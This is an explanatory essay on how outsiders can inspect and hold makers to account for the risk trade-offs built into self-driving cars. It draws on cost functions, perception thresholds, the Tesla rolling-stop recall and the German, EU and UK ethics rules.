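# Transparency of ethical decision-making in self-driving cars: how outsiders can check it and hold someone to account

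## Where a self-driving car makes ethical judgements

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving without human supervision, at least under set conditions such as a mapped city or dry weather. In ordinary traffic, the system continually makes decisions that divide risk between its passengers and everyone else, including vulnerable road users (people without a protective vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists). Engineers settle most of these decisions in advance through numbers, rules and training data that the people at risk never see. The transparency of ethical decision-making concerns whether outsiders, such as regulators, auditors, crash investigators, courts and researchers, can find out how these decisions are made, test them against stated principles and hold someone to account for them.

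In this field, risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. A car can therefore shift risk from one person to another even on a trip where nobody is harmed. An ethical assessment is any step at which the system trades off one person's safety, or a legal or social norm, against something else. Such a step counts even if the designers didn't think of it as ethical, and they may well not have.

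### Passing a cyclist

A car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street, with one vehicle approaching in the other lane and another close behind, has to trade off the risks to everyone involved. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Urmson and colleagues, describes how Boss, the winner of a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles, divided the work of driving among a perception subsystem that observed the surroundings, a planner that produced a path, and a controller that carried it out. Self-driving systems commonly also have a prediction stage between perception and planning. Some newer systems use a planner that is a neural network trained on data, and its trade-offs may not exist as written rules.

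Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to estimate what objects are around the car and where they are. It might classify a shape ahead as probably a cyclist and estimate her position to within some margin of error. Somebody has to decide how confident the system must be before it treats the shape as a person. A higher threshold reduces needless braking for the passengers but increases the risk that the car fails to recognise a real cyclist.

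Prediction estimates where everyone will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will most likely hold her line, but she might swerve round a pothole, and the designers must settle how improbable a swerve has to be before the car stops allowing for it. If they ignore anything rarer than one in a hundred, she carries what is left of the risk. If they allow for every conceivable swerve, the car crawls along behind her and the driver at the back may run into it. (Failures in these early stages can kill, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car struck a pedestrian.)

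The planner then compares trajectories, which are possible paths with a speed set at every point. Often it uses a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest. A weight in the formula sets how much one consideration counts. The transfer of risk is easiest to see at this stage, because moving left gives the cyclist room but brings the car nearer to the oncoming vehicle. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* asks whether the car should drive closer to a single cyclist to lower the risk of hitting a car with four people in it. Adding up expected harm may favour the four, while a rule that protects the unprotected first would favour the cyclist, who has no bodywork around her and would probably come off worse in any one collision. Engineering alone cannot settle which approach is right. One answer is to give cyclists extra space,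 as Google's car did when it detected them in the lane, according to road.cc, a cycling news site. However, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which presents a Munich planner built to spread risk fairly, warns that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which takes time that transport economists value in money. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites the values that the US Department of Transportation then recommended: $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. On those figures, a twenty-second wait costs a lone passenger about seven cents. If deaths are the only harm counted, the wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 127 million. With four passengers, that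 threshold rises to about 1 in 32 million, so the cyclist gets less protection because more people are delayed. Manufacturers don't have to calculate this way, but any car that ever overtakes has some rate at which it trades delay against danger, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. No vehicle follows its path exactly. If a car can stray 15 centimetres either way, a planned gap of one metre from a cyclist may turn out to be 85 centimetres. The designers can either widen the planned gap to allow for this error or leave the cyclist with less room. A limit on braking force raises a similar issue. A low limit keeps passengers comfortable and protects the car behind, but it lengthens the distance the car needs to stop for whoever is in front.

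A Google patent that Goodall discusses sets out such weights explicitly. In its example, a car waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and the software decides whether to pull into the next lane for a better view. For each bad event, it multiplies a magnitude by a probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the view from one camera has the same penalty, with a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%. The penalties for the four kinds of collision in the table add up to 6.5, while the penalty for interfering with a planned right turn is 50. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples, and deployed cars may not use them. Still, anyone who can read such a table can see that interfering with the turn counts for more than all four collisions combined, and can ask why.

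### Why everyday choices matter more than dilemmas

Public debate has mostly focused on the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, a car must either hit a child or swerve and kill its passenger. Goodall objects that such cases offer only two options, when a real driver has many, and that they treat every outcome as certain. A car in traffic might instead estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run out, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear.

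Dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit are good stress tests for ethical rules. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, a rule that minimises total harm will always hit the rider with the helmet, and most people will see that the rule is flawed. A large enough fleet will also eventually face a few real dilemmas. But these cases can't show an engineer how much room a car should leave a cyclist in ordinary driving.

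That ordinary decision matters because cars repeat it many times. Suppose one setting for passing distance carries a 1 in 10 million chance of striking the cyclist and a slightly tighter setting carries 2 in 10 million. No single rider would notice the difference, but over 100 million overtakings the tighter setting produces ten more collisions, and the designers chose it perhaps years before any of them happened. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sums this up in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* as "Algorithms become policy." His example is speed. No car moving faster than walking pace can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, and nobody will accept walking pace, so someone has to choose how much faster cars may go. Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the choice either. Himmelreich cites research in Portland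 in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and a system trained to imitate drivers could learn the same pattern.

Small shifts of position can also move harm from one group to another. Dolgov and Urmson (2013), in *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, patented for Google a way of setting a car's sideways position in its lane based on nearby objects. In the first claim of another patent with the same title, the computer classifies neighbouring vehicles as motorcycles, cars or trucks. Goodall considers a car with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Edging away from the truck lowers total expected harm, since a crash with the small car would probably be less severe. Over millions of miles, it also means slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers and slightly more for people in small cars, who were not asked. Goodall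 thinks the public might accept this if the maker disclosed how the software apportions risk and gave a coherent reason for it.

### A value judgement inside perception

Passing distance at least looks like a moral question once someone points it out. The confidence threshold in perception looks like statistics.

Let *p* be the probability, according to the network that reads the camera image, that an object is a person. If the system ignores the object and it is a person, that is a miss. If the system reacts and there was nobody there, that is a false alarm, and the car brakes for nothing. Ignoring the object has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss; reacting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the system should treat the object as a person whenever

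*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

If missing a cyclist is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the car should slow down when the probability *p* that a cyclist is there is greater than 1/(1 + *R*). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad (*R* = 1) and 1/51, or about 2%, if a miss is 50 times as bad. So when the network gives a dim shape a 10% chance of being a cyclist, the car ignores it if *R* is 1 but slows down if *R* is 50, even with the same camera and picture.

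Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that the standard practice of picking the most likely category is the equal-cost rule, which treats mistaking a pedestrian for road as no worse than mistaking road for a pedestrian. Hardly anyone believes that, but a team that never discusses how serious each error is will build it in. They found no explicit mention of the problem in the recommendations of the German, European or international ethics commissions on automated driving. A very low threshold for detecting pedestrians has its own drawback, since a car that brakes for every shadow is useless and may cause rear-end collisions. Any choice of threshold therefore involves weighing one kind of error against the other.

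Chan and colleagues tried asking the public how heavily a car should weigh each kind of recognition mistake. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers in an online survey that used photographs of European streets. Each question highlighted one object, and the respondent rated how bad it would be to mistake it for something else, on a scale from 1 (no worse than confusing a car with a bus) to 1,000,000. The survey randomly assigned each person to answer either as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it. Those answering as someone outside the car rated mistaking a human for drivable road about six times as severe as those answering as passengers did.

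The researchers then put the answers into the decision rule of an image-recognition network and counted the people it missed within 46.5 metres, which they assumed was the braking distance at 50 km/h.

| Source of the costs | People overlooked within 46.5 m | People overlooked within 20.6 m (30 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (the default) | 745 | 90 |
| Respondents answering as outsiders | 607 | 82 |
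| Respondents answering as passengers | 534 | 77 |

Both sets of penalties chosen by the public did better than the default, though with the passengers' penalties, the share of what the network labelled human that really was human fell slightly, from 88.2% to 85.0%. The outsiders cared more than the passengers about missing people, but their penalties produced a system that missed more of them. This happened because only the ratios between penalties affect the rule. The outsiders had also set higher penalties for seeing a human where there was none, which partly cancelled the effect of their higher penalties for missing people.

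Chan and colleagues do not recommend putting these numbers in a car. They tested one camera-based component, and in a full vehicle radar, lidar or a cautious planner might catch what the camera missed. Respondents on average called the survey challenging, and the "outsiders" saw every scene from the car's point of view. Even so, the result should worry anyone who would judge a car by its maker's stated values, because values that were sincere and accurately entered produced behaviour that the people who held them probably did not want. An evaluator needs these numbers and a count of the people the system overlooks when it uses them.

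### What transparency and accountability mean

A self-driving car is transparent to a given audience when true and usable information on how it reaches its decisions is available to them. Publishing the 2% threshold would not be enough by itself, because a cyclist who reads "2%" on a website learns very little. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) say that transparency exists when relevant and understandable information about some thing X is available and accessible to an audience A, and is sufficient for A's purpose P. They call it moral transparency when the purpose is to give an account of how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals.

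Transparency requires more than openness, if openness is understood as an attitude. A company can openly release ten thousand pages that nobody can interpret, and a leak can make a company transparent against its will. The reason for a 2% threshold is unavailable if nobody recorded it, and available but inaccessible if the maker recorded it but refuses to hand it over.

Hayes and colleagues also separate transparency *of* an algorithm from transparency *concerning* it. For the passing car, the former covers the threshold, the weights and the code. The latter covers the people and institutions around them: who settled on 50 to 1, what alternatives they considered, who signed it off and who can change it in next month's update. A regulator with the full source code might still be unable to answer any of these questions. Borrowing from other philosophers, Hayes and colleagues use "value transparency"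 to mean disclosing a system's goal and the reasons for thinking it worthwhile. They separate this from evidence of how the designers translated the goal into software and how well the result performs. In the survey, the values were plain but the performance was a surprise, which shows why the separation is useful.

An explanation is an account of why the system made one decision, so it is narrower than transparency. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. A dashboard message reading "slowing for cyclist" is unfaithful if the planner braked for a shadow.

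Accountability is a relation in which an identified party must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), written about government offices rather than cars, divides this relation into responsibility, answerability and sanction, though writers on the subject include sanction somewhat less consistently. Answerability requires one party to be able and willing to give its reasons and the other to be entitled to demand them. Suppose an injured cyclist can demand reasons from the company that runs the robotaxi, but the threshold was set by a software supplier that owes her no explanation. The company may then give her a truthful answer that leaves out the decision that mattered, the supplier's choice of threshold.

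An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated norms. A manufacturer can audit itself well, but external evaluation must be done by a body that did not build the system and does not answer to its builder. A consultant whom the manufacturer hires and can dismiss may not count as external.

The audiences for all this want different things.

| Audience | What it wants to know | What it can use |
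|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether to ride, and what the car is doing now | A plain account of how the car drives; short, faithful explanations |
| Public, including cyclists | How much risk the fleet puts on them, and who agreed to it | Published principles with reasons; collision rates by type of road user |
| Regulator | Whether the system meets its requirements, and still does after an update | Test results, thresholds and weights, records of who approved changes |
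| Crash investigator | What produced this manoeuvre | Timed sensor data, predictions, rejected trajectories, the exact software version |
| Court | Who breached a duty, and whether the breach caused the injury | Expert explanation of the evidence; documents on who knew and who decided |

Not everyone needs access to all the information about how a car makes ethical judgements. Hayes and colleagues accept that a maker may keep some details confidential, provided it justifies the restriction and an agency with real powers can still inspect them. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* likewise treats transparency to auditors as an indirect route to public accountability, alongside direct disclosure. For the cyclist, the indirect route may be the only practical one. She did not buy the car or accept its terms of service, she has no screen to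 read as it passes, and the company that built it holds the data that would show how it weighed her safety.

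## Why crash records are not enough for an outside evaluator

Outside evaluators have three reasons to ask for the thresholds and weights in a self-driving car's software as well as its crash records: outcomes don't show why the car acted as it did, serious harm is rare, and a company can't be held to account for a trade-off that nobody else can see. Crash records do let an evaluator without access to the software count injuries, which are what most people care about in the end. Police, hospitals and insurers keep these records, so they don't depend on the manufacturer's cooperation.

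### The argument for disclosure

Suppose a self-driving car passes a cyclist too closely and clips her. The police report would look much the same whatever the cause, though each cause calls for a different remedy. The perception software's confidence threshold for classifying her as a person may have been set too high. The prediction stage may have ruled out a swerve, or the planner may have given little weight to her safety. A braking limit set for passenger comfort may have left the car unable to slow in time. A loose sensor could also have caused the same crash, with no trade-off involved.

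Data from more crashes would help separate these explanations, but crashes are rare relative to the distance driven. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, consider it impractical to prove safety statistically through road testing because the cars would have to drive so far. They add that when a fleet repeatedly puts extra risk on the same groups, the pattern is hard to detect because it emerges only as similar outcomes accumulate.

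The last premise is that outsiders can't hold a company to account for a choice they don't know about. If a regulator doesn't know that a company accepted a narrower gap to save three seconds each time its cars overtake, it can't ask why. Hayes and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can effectively challenge or correct an algorithm without knowing enough about it.

A court could still make the company pay for every injury, whatever the reason. That would compensate the cyclist and give the company a motive to injure fewer people, but the motive would be stronger for injuries that cost the company more. Lim and Taeihagh describe an extreme scenario in which a manufacturer lowers its costs by programming its cars to drive more carefully in affluent districts, because damages in the United States can depend on the income that a victim's dependents lose. They don't claim that any company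 does this. An outsider would struggle to detect it from crash records, because differences in traffic and road layout also affect how many crashes each district has.

Before a self-driving car has hurt many people, someone who wants to judge how it divides risk needs both its crash record and information about how it makes decisions.

### Two fleets with the same injury rate

An invented example shows how much crash data an evaluator would need. Fleet A and Fleet B each injure 4 people per million kilometres. In Fleet A, 3 of the 4 are cyclists and 1 is a car occupant. In Fleet B, 2 are cyclists and 2 are car occupants. The fleets would tie in a ranking by injury rate.

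How many injuries must Fleet A cause before an evaluator can say with reasonable confidence that its split isn't even? By the usual conventions, the test should have only a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a fleet whose split is even (the significance level) and an 80% chance of catching one whose true share is 75% (the power). With the normal approximation, a standard shortcut for calculations with proportions, the number of injuries needed is

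*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)]² ≈ 29.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much the share would vary by chance, and the divisor is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. At 4 injuries per million kilometres, 29 injuries take about 7 million kilometres. By then Fleet A has injured about 22 cyclists, compared with 14 or 15 under an even split.

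Smaller differences take far longer, because the number of injuries needed grows roughly with the square of the shrinking gap.

| Cyclists' true share of injuries | Injuries needed to tell it from 50% | Distance at 4 injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29 | about 7 million km |
| 60% | 194 | about 49 million km |
| 55% | about 780 | about 195 million km |

Comparing the fleets with each other, rather than one fleet with an even split, requires about 58 injuries in each, because both shares are then uncertain. If 1 injury in 50 is fatal, a fleet would drive about 360 million kilometres before recording 29 deaths.

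How long it takes to drive these distances depends on the size of the fleet. A thousand cars each driving 200 kilometres a day cover 7 million kilometres in just over five weeks, so an evaluator with a large operator's records could detect a split as lopsided as Fleet A's fairly soon. With the same cars, it would take more than two and a half years to detect a 55% share and about five years to accumulate the 29 deaths. The company will have changed its software many times by then, so the evaluator will be judging a mixture of versions, most of them no longer on the road.

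Even if crash records clearly showed that Fleet A injured more cyclists than Fleet B, they wouldn't show why. Fleet A might operate in a city with more cyclists. Or its planning software might weight an injury to an occupant three times as heavily as the same injury to a cyclist, while Fleet B's software weights them equally. Anyone who could read the two cost functions would see that difference before either fleet was on the road.

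However, an evaluator couldn't predict injuries from the weights. A 3 to 1 weighting doesn't produce a 3 to 1 split in injuries, because the result also depends on the traffic, what the sensors miss and how often the planner has a real choice. The survey by Chan and colleagues is another reason not to infer results directly from the numbers, since penalties from people more worried about pedestrians produced a system that overlooked more pedestrians. The weights still give an evaluator an early reason to look for a difference and to question the people who set them.

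### What manufacturers have disclosed

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) studied what companies had published about ethics. They asked the 66 companies that held a Californian permit to test automated vehicles in June 2020 for business and technical reports from the previous five years, and searched the companies' websites. They collected 86 documents from 29 companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Toyota and Mercedes-Benz. They read the documents for 21 ethical issues, adapted from a published comparison of AI ethics guidelines, and then checked their reading with an automated keyword search for each issue.

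More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, and none addressed the category of fairness, non-discrimination and justice. The researchers also found no trolley-type dilemmas, although several companies accepted that crashes would happen. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of humans and other road users ahead of its contents. Martinho and colleagues speculate that Nuro could be more open because it has no passengers. This seems plausible, since people might not buy a car that would put others' safety ahead of their own.

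The study has limits. Companies write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, and the engineers may have discussed subjects that the reports leave out. The researchers used only documents they could save as PDF files, which excluded blog posts and web pages, and more than half of the permit holders contributed no documents. The newest documents are six years old.

The lack of trolley cases matters little for ordinary driving. The lack of any mention of fairness is more significant, because how to divide risk between cyclists and passengers is a question of fairness even if a company doesn't describe it that way.

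The documents did cover some everyday choices under the heading of safety. One of Intel's reports said that a car passing a parked vehicle should go slowly enough to avoid a child who emerges from behind it, even in the worst case. To test whether a company follows this principle, an outsider would have to know how fast it assumes the child runs. Another Intel report promised that the car would always brake in time unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast", but it didn't give a speed either.

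Tesla's "rolling stop" shows how long a choice can operate without a crash to draw attention to it. It was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance feature that a person had to supervise, so these cars were not fully self-driving, but the software made the same kind of decision. Tesla described the feature in a public filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, 2022). According to the filing, Tesla released software on 20 October 2020 that let a car pass through an all-way stop, where every driver must halt, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without first stopping.

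The car would do this only if seven conditions held:

- someone had enabled the function in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

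The function traded a legal norm, and possibly some safety, for convenience, although Tesla's engineers had plainly thought about safety and plenty of human drivers roll through such junctions with less care. Tesla met NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day, fifteen months after the release. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla disabled the function through a software update. Tesla describes the recall as proactive in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

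Tesla told the regulator that it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, so an evaluator working from crash records would have found nothing. The list of conditions fits on half a page, but an outsider could use it to ask which pedestrians count as relevant and how confident the perception software must be that nobody is there. The answers depend on the thresholds that engineers set in that software.

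Owners could find the function in their settings, and nothing in the filing suggests that Tesla hid it. But pedestrians could not check the settings of an approaching car, and the filing's chronology lists no discussion with the regulator before January 2022.

Removing the setting didn't end the problem. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a much larger recall, of 362,758 Tesla vehicles, and NHTSA's examples again included cars failing to come to a complete stop. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who had only checked that the old setting was off would have missed this behaviour.

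Unlike most manufacturers, Mercedes-Benz publicly stated a priority, then withdrew it. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo, a manager responsible for driver assistance and safety systems, discussed what a future self-driving Mercedes should do if it could save either its occupants or someone outside. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, quoted his answer as "Save the one in the car." Taylor also covered the interview for *Car and Driver* and remarked there that carmakers had avoided the subject until then, as WGBH (2016) noted.

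The parent company, Daimler, disowned the statement within about two weeks. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces Daimler's reply in full. Daimler called the quotation incorrect and said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. It also said that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants and that German law would not permit one.

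Without a transcript, it's hard to know whether von Hugo misspoke, the quotation left something out, or the company changed its position under pressure. A manufacturer has reasons to avoid a clear answer. In a survey of 1,928 people that Taylor describes, most thought it more ethical for a car to sacrifice its occupants than to hit pedestrians, but most said they would not buy a car unless it put their own safety first.

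Von Hugo's reported reasoning also shows how one outcome can have different reasons behind it. In Taylor's fuller account, he argued that crashes are complex, that nobody knows what will happen to the people a car swerves to avoid, and that the car should therefore save those it knows it can save. His argument is about certainty, but a company that simply favoured its customers would build a car that behaved identically in most crashes. The two policies would lead to different behaviour only when the car was surer of saving the pedestrian than the passenger, and crash records might never include such a case.

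Daimler's correction also leaves open how its cars would divide risk in ordinary traffic. Daimler promised the highest possible level of safety for all road users, but a car overtaking a cyclist can't give everyone that at once, so someone still has to choose how wide a gap to leave.

### Arguments against disclosure

Outsiders can reasonably expect a fuller account of a driving decision from a manufacturer than from a human driver. A driver decides in the moment, and her habits affect only the people around one car. An engineering team settles a passing distance months in advance, with time to discuss it, and thousands of cars then apply the result. A driver probably couldn't state how she weighs one risk against another, and her account after a crash may be mistaken or self-serving. People accept this largely because they have no alternative. With software, they can read a written cost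 function, although a planner trained on data is a harder case. The manufacturer's account still doesn't have to be perfect. If a court can work with a driver's rough account of what she was thinking, it can often work with a rough but honest account from a manufacturer.

A more serious objection is that performance matters more than explanation. Von Hugo made a version of it in Taylor's interview, saying that 99 per cent of the engineering work goes into avoiding such situations and that the car will be far better than the average driver. If a fleet would halve injuries, people will suffer avoidable injuries while it is kept off the road until its maker has explained every weight.

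Whether this succeeds depends on who benefits. Suppose human drivers on the same roads injure 4 cyclists and 4 occupants per million kilometres. Fleet A, which injures 3 cyclists and 1 occupant over the same distance, makes both groups safer, so there is a strong case for letting it operate while the questions continue. Now suppose human drivers injure 2 cyclists and 6 occupants. Fleet A still halves total injuries, but it injures 3 cyclists for every 2 injured by human drivers. Lim and Taeihagh note that people may consider it unethical to make some people safer at others' expense, even if total deaths fall.

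A good crash record is a reason not to require full explanation before deployment, at least where injuries have fallen for every group. It is a weaker reason to keep the weights secret, because a safer fleet may still distribute the remaining risk badly. New software has no record yet, so neither argument applies to it.

Other critics doubt that disclosure achieves what its supporters expect. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question whether seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. In *Managing Opacity*, Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) also question whether organisations behave more responsibly once others can see their decisions. For self-driving cars, disclosure could go wrong in at least three ways.

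A company could publish ten thousand pages that nobody can interpret. Hayes and colleagues distinguish opacity caused by secrecy, by the audience's lack of technical skill, and by a system so complex that even experts can't follow it. Publication addresses only the first. Lim and Taeihagh doubt that most individuals have the time, resources and expertise to make sense of explanations of algorithmic decisions. This is a good argument for giving the detail to a body with the staff to examine it, and for asking companies specific questions, such as how the planner's penalty for striking a cyclist compares with its penalty for injuring a passenger.

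Disclosure may also mislead. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency pushes people to conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. An engineering team might narrow the passing gap because test passengers complained about slow journeys, then tell the public that it did so to keep traffic flowing. Nguyen is concerned with experts who must justify themselves to the public. A technical evaluator is better placed than the public to spot an invented reason, because she can compare it with the test reports and the dates of the software changes. But engineers who expect a regulator to read their minutes may still write blander ones, and a company may still choose the explanation that shifts blame elsewhere.

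Hayes and colleagues mention that an owner may keep an algorithm secret to stop people from manipulating it. If drivers learned exactly how small a gap would make a self-driving car give way, some would cut in front of it. But they might learn that anyway by driving beside the cars for a month, so secrecy protects less here than it does for a fraud detector. If publishing the exact value would cause real trouble, a regulator can inspect it in confidence, which also protects trade secrets.

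The remaining objection is about what a company should disclose. Lim and Taeihagh, drawing on earlier work, argue that explaining single decisions is not useful for identifying discrimination, which shows only when someone compares how the system treats many people. For example, a fleet might pass 10,000 cyclists and store a true explanation each time, such as "a van was approaching, so the car left 1.1 metres" or "the road was clear, so the car left 1.5 metres". No single entry would look wrong, but sorting the entries by district might show that cars leave cyclists 30 centimetres less room on average in one part of the city than in another, in similar traffic.

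A right to an explanation would not uncover this, however faithful each explanation was. A cyclist could receive a completely true account of her own crash and never learn that the same cars leave more room for cyclists across town. Lim and Taeihagh want regulators to review the whole system's inputs, outputs and logic, and to keep doing so as the algorithms change. Such a review would require more disclosure than individual explanations do, including records of ordinary driving as well as the weights and the crash reports.

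## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be checked

Even a regulator with complete records of how a fleet drives needs a standard to judge its driving by. If the cars leave cyclists 30 centimetres less room in one district than in another, someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure. A principle such as "protect vulnerable road users" is too vague to be that standard, because almost any manufacturer could claim to follow it.

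To turn a principle into a test, someone has to decide what to measure, under what conditions, which result counts as a failure and what evidence the evaluator will accept. A requirement for overtaking might be that, on a dry road at 30 to 50 km/h, the car leaves a cyclist at least 1.5 metres of room in at least 99% of passes, measured by an instrument the manufacturer doesn't control. These figures are invented, but a car can pass or fail such a test, and people who disagree about the principle can argue about whether 1.5 metres and 99% are the right thresholds.

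Testing ordinary behaviour takes far less driving than counting injuries. A car that left too little room in exactly 1% of passes would get through *n* passes without a failure with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. That probability falls to 5% when

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.

If the car completes 299 passes without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. Getting the same confidence for a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes. The passes must be a fair sample of the streets where the car operates, since an evaluator would learn little about other manoeuvres from 299 repetitions of one on a test track. The evaluator also has to assume that a wider gap means fewer injuries, which is likely, but this test can't confirm it.

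### What the main codes require

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for the transport ministry. Rule 2 allows the licensing of automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Rule 5 requires cars to drive defensively and pose "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and those who create the risk may not sacrifice people who had no part in it.

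Rule 9 would be hard for an evaluator to check, because it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". A car that steers towards one person instead of three reduces the number of injuries, but it also arguably offsets one victim against three others. The commission accepted in rule 8 that nobody can program genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question. The ban on using personal features to choose between people is much clearer, and it is the part that lawmakers took up.

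In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving required an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics when harm to someone is unavoidable. This summary of the Act comes from Hölzer (2025), a review article in *Enter Technico* by a doctoral candidate who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also contains a clause against weighing personal characteristics.

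Rule 12, the commission's main demand for transparency, entitles the public to information about the new technology. Under the same rule, guidance for programming the cars should be as transparent as possible, communicated to the public and open to review by a suitable independent body. The rule does not necessarily cover the weights in any particular car, so a manufacturer could follow published guidance in full and still keep its weights confidential.

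An expert group advising the European Commission went further. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, made 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers. These are the ones that matter most to an outside evaluator:

| Recommendation | What the group asked for |
|---|---|
| 1. Reduce physical harm | An objective baseline and shared measures for comparing automated with ordinary vehicles |
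| 5. Redress unequal vulnerability | Different behaviour around pedestrians or cyclists, if they need it to have the same level of protection as others |
| 6. Manage dilemmas through risk distribution | Crash behaviour that follows from how the car distributes risk all the time |
| 12. Audit algorithms | Investment in tools, field experiments and tests that detect unwanted effects |
| 14. Reduce opacity | Explanations that users can understand, open communication of what the system can do and is for, and traceable outcomes |
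| 16. Identify obligations | A shared map of who must do what |
| 18. Ensure accountability | Forums where those involved must explain the system's operation, and a system that is not too complex, opaque or unpredictable to explain |

Recommendation 14 sets no pass mark. An evaluator could set one for traceability by choosing 50 episodes of hard braking at random and asking the manufacturer to name the object and the estimate that triggered each. The manufacturer would fail if its answers disagreed with the car's logs in more than, say, two cases. It is harder to test whether an explanation is "understandable", because one that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a passenger. The recommendation also focuses on users rather than other people on the road, such as cyclists.

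ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of safety in autonomous vehicles, offers guidance that companies can follow or ignore. Unlike an approval test, it has no pass or fail result.

Great Britain is still writing its standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles and to consider it when deciding whether a car may drive itself. The draft, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), has ten principles and uses a careful and competent human driver as the minimum standard. Under principle 6, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 requires them to interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and lists cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people among those who need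 consideration.

The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework in the second half of 2027.

The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and collision figures would arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. Its principles instead describe behaviour, which examiners can test before authorisation. The department reasons that if every car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the roads will become safer overall. That seems plausible, but until the fleets have driven a long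 way, examiners can check only the behaviour, not its effect on safety.

The draft also has no principle on explainability, which the department thinks other parts of the framework can handle better. The Department for Transport's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that 61% of the 61 respondents to this question agreed with leaving out explainability and two other topics, while 26% disagreed. Some critics argued that the omission could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions and make fairness harder to ensure. Principle 6 illustrates their concern, because a regulator couldn't tell from injury figures alone whether the software had caused a disproportionate increase in risk. If explainability becomes a firm requirement elsewhere, its absence from the statement will matter much less.

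### Three principles and their tests

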